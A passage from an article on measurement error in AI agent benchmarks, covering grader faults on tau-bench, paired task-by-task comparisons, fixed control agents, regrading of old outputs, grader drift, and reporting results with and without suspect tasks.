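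The hierarchical bootstrap cannot correct this, because it resamples unsolvable scenarios, and tasks that need a page a website has since removed, along with the others and counts them as very hard. Consistent success isn't proof of skill either, because a memorised solution passes every time, as the replay script showed.

A fault in a grader can affect thousands of results at once. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined τ-bench airline results on Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than one written for the benchmark, across nine models and 41 tasks.

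The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general agent often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation, so the software recorded a failure. Only 51% of its conversations received a grade, compared with 98% for the specialised agent. Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations without running any agent again. The general agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which eliminated the gap between the two agents.

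The general agent's results covered at least 360 conversations, so the simple formula would have given a margin of at most 5 points around the 30% score, and the interval would have excluded the corrected score. Most of the added passes came from tasks that an agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, which is a weak test of ability. But in 23 ungraded conversations, the agent had correctly made a required change.

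The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the fault and added a warning, but the recorded scores had not changed by early November 2026. Reporting the share of runs that the grader judged, as Liu recommends, would have exposed the problem.

### Running both agents side by side

Evaluators can keep some shared faults from distorting a comparison by running both agents in the same period on the same configurations, so that a broken website affects both. Alternating the agents task by task works better than testing one on Monday and the other on Friday, because a short outage is more likely to affect them equally.

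Using the same tasks also reduces noise. If A and B are two agents' results on a task, the variance of their difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Agents tend to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones, so their results are usually positively correlated. Suppose one agent passes 240 of 400 independent tasks and another passes 220, a gap of 5 points. If the evaluator compares only these totals, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 7 points. But if the first agent passed 40 tasks that the second failed, and the second passed 20 that the first failed, comparing them task by task reduces the margin to about 4 points, and the gap is significant. When several tasks share an app or scenario, the evaluator should calculate the differences by group.

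Averaging several attempts reduces the noise further. On HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang estimates that a model must lead by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant when the evaluator compares only overall scores from single attempts. Comparing results problem by problem lowers the required lead to 8 points, and also averaging repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Side-by-side runs do not repair faulty tasks, which can still lower both scores or favour one agent. On live websites, repeated runs also help less if they are done close together in time. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports averages of three runs on refreshed tasks, with a second attempt at tasks that failed because a site blocked the browser. Three runs in one week would still all use that week's versions of the websites.

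### A fixed agent as a control

Developers who want to compare a new agent with one tested months ago can run the older agent again alongside the new one. Suppose the older agent scored 60% in March but scores 52% in September, when the new agent scores 63%. The new agent appears 3 points better if developers use the older agent's published March score, but 11 points better if they use its September score. The older agent's 8-point fall is an estimate of how much the test changed.

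This works only if the older agent stays the same. The evaluator has to keep the agent's software, instructions and settings, and preferably use a model with downloadable weights, because a company may update or withdraw a model it hosts. The control agent's scores also vary between runs. If their standard deviation is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point change in the test takes about nine control runs in each period.

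The evaluator shouldn't add the 8 points to every other score from September, because the new agent may cope better with the changed websites, as some models did when Bai and colleagues deliberately disturbed the websites in their tests. If so, part of its 11-point lead comes from that resilience.

Unlike repeated runs, regrading an agent's old outputs can show how much its score changes when its work stays the same. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EverydayBench* with 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. Their grader checks an agent's claims against the current version of the web pages it cites. The average score for one fixed set of outputs fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Since the outputs were the same, the agent could not have caused the drop, which the team attributes to changes on the web.

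The researchers also ran three agents again 30 days later and graded the new outputs promptly. Those scores showed no systematic decline. The old answers had gone out of date, but the tasks had not become noticeably harder. An evaluator who grades one agent's answers immediately and another's a month later could therefore put the second agent about 8 points behind solely because of the delay.

If the grader is a language model, it may change as well. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes having the grader regularly score a fixed set of examples that also have human verdicts. Because the examples and verdicts stay the same, a change in the grader's scores on them suggests that the grader has changed.

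Laboratories use controls in a similar way. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends testing stable reference materials among the real samples and deciding in advance what result should stop the experiment. If a reference test fails, researchers set aside everything measured since the last good one. A benchmark team could rerun its control agent every few days and, if a run is abnormal, treat all results since the last normal one as suspect.

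### Results with and without suspect tasks

The same paper advises researchers to report which records they rejected and whether excluding them changes the conclusions. Agent evaluators can do the same for tasks that fail an integrity check, depend on a website that has changed, or cause very different agents to fail in identical ways.

Suppose two agents attempt 400 tasks, of which 40 are suspect.

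| Tasks included | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 248 (62.0%) | 240 (60.0%) |
| The 40 suspect tasks | 24 | 8 |
| The other 360 | 224 (62.2%) | 232 (64.4%) |

Agent A leads on the full benchmark, but Agent B leads when the suspect tasks are excluded. The evaluator should publish both results and inspect the 40 suspect tasks before naming a winner. If Agent A found valid solutions to tasks that only looked broken, its lead is real. If it passed because the graders were lenient, the lower row is the better comparison. Each row also needs its own confidence interval, since a 2-point gap on 360 tasks may be due to chance.

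The evaluator should choose the suspect tasks by a fixed rule before seeing the scores, and use the same list for both agents. Otherwise the evaluator could easily look harder for faults in the tasks that a favoured agent failed.
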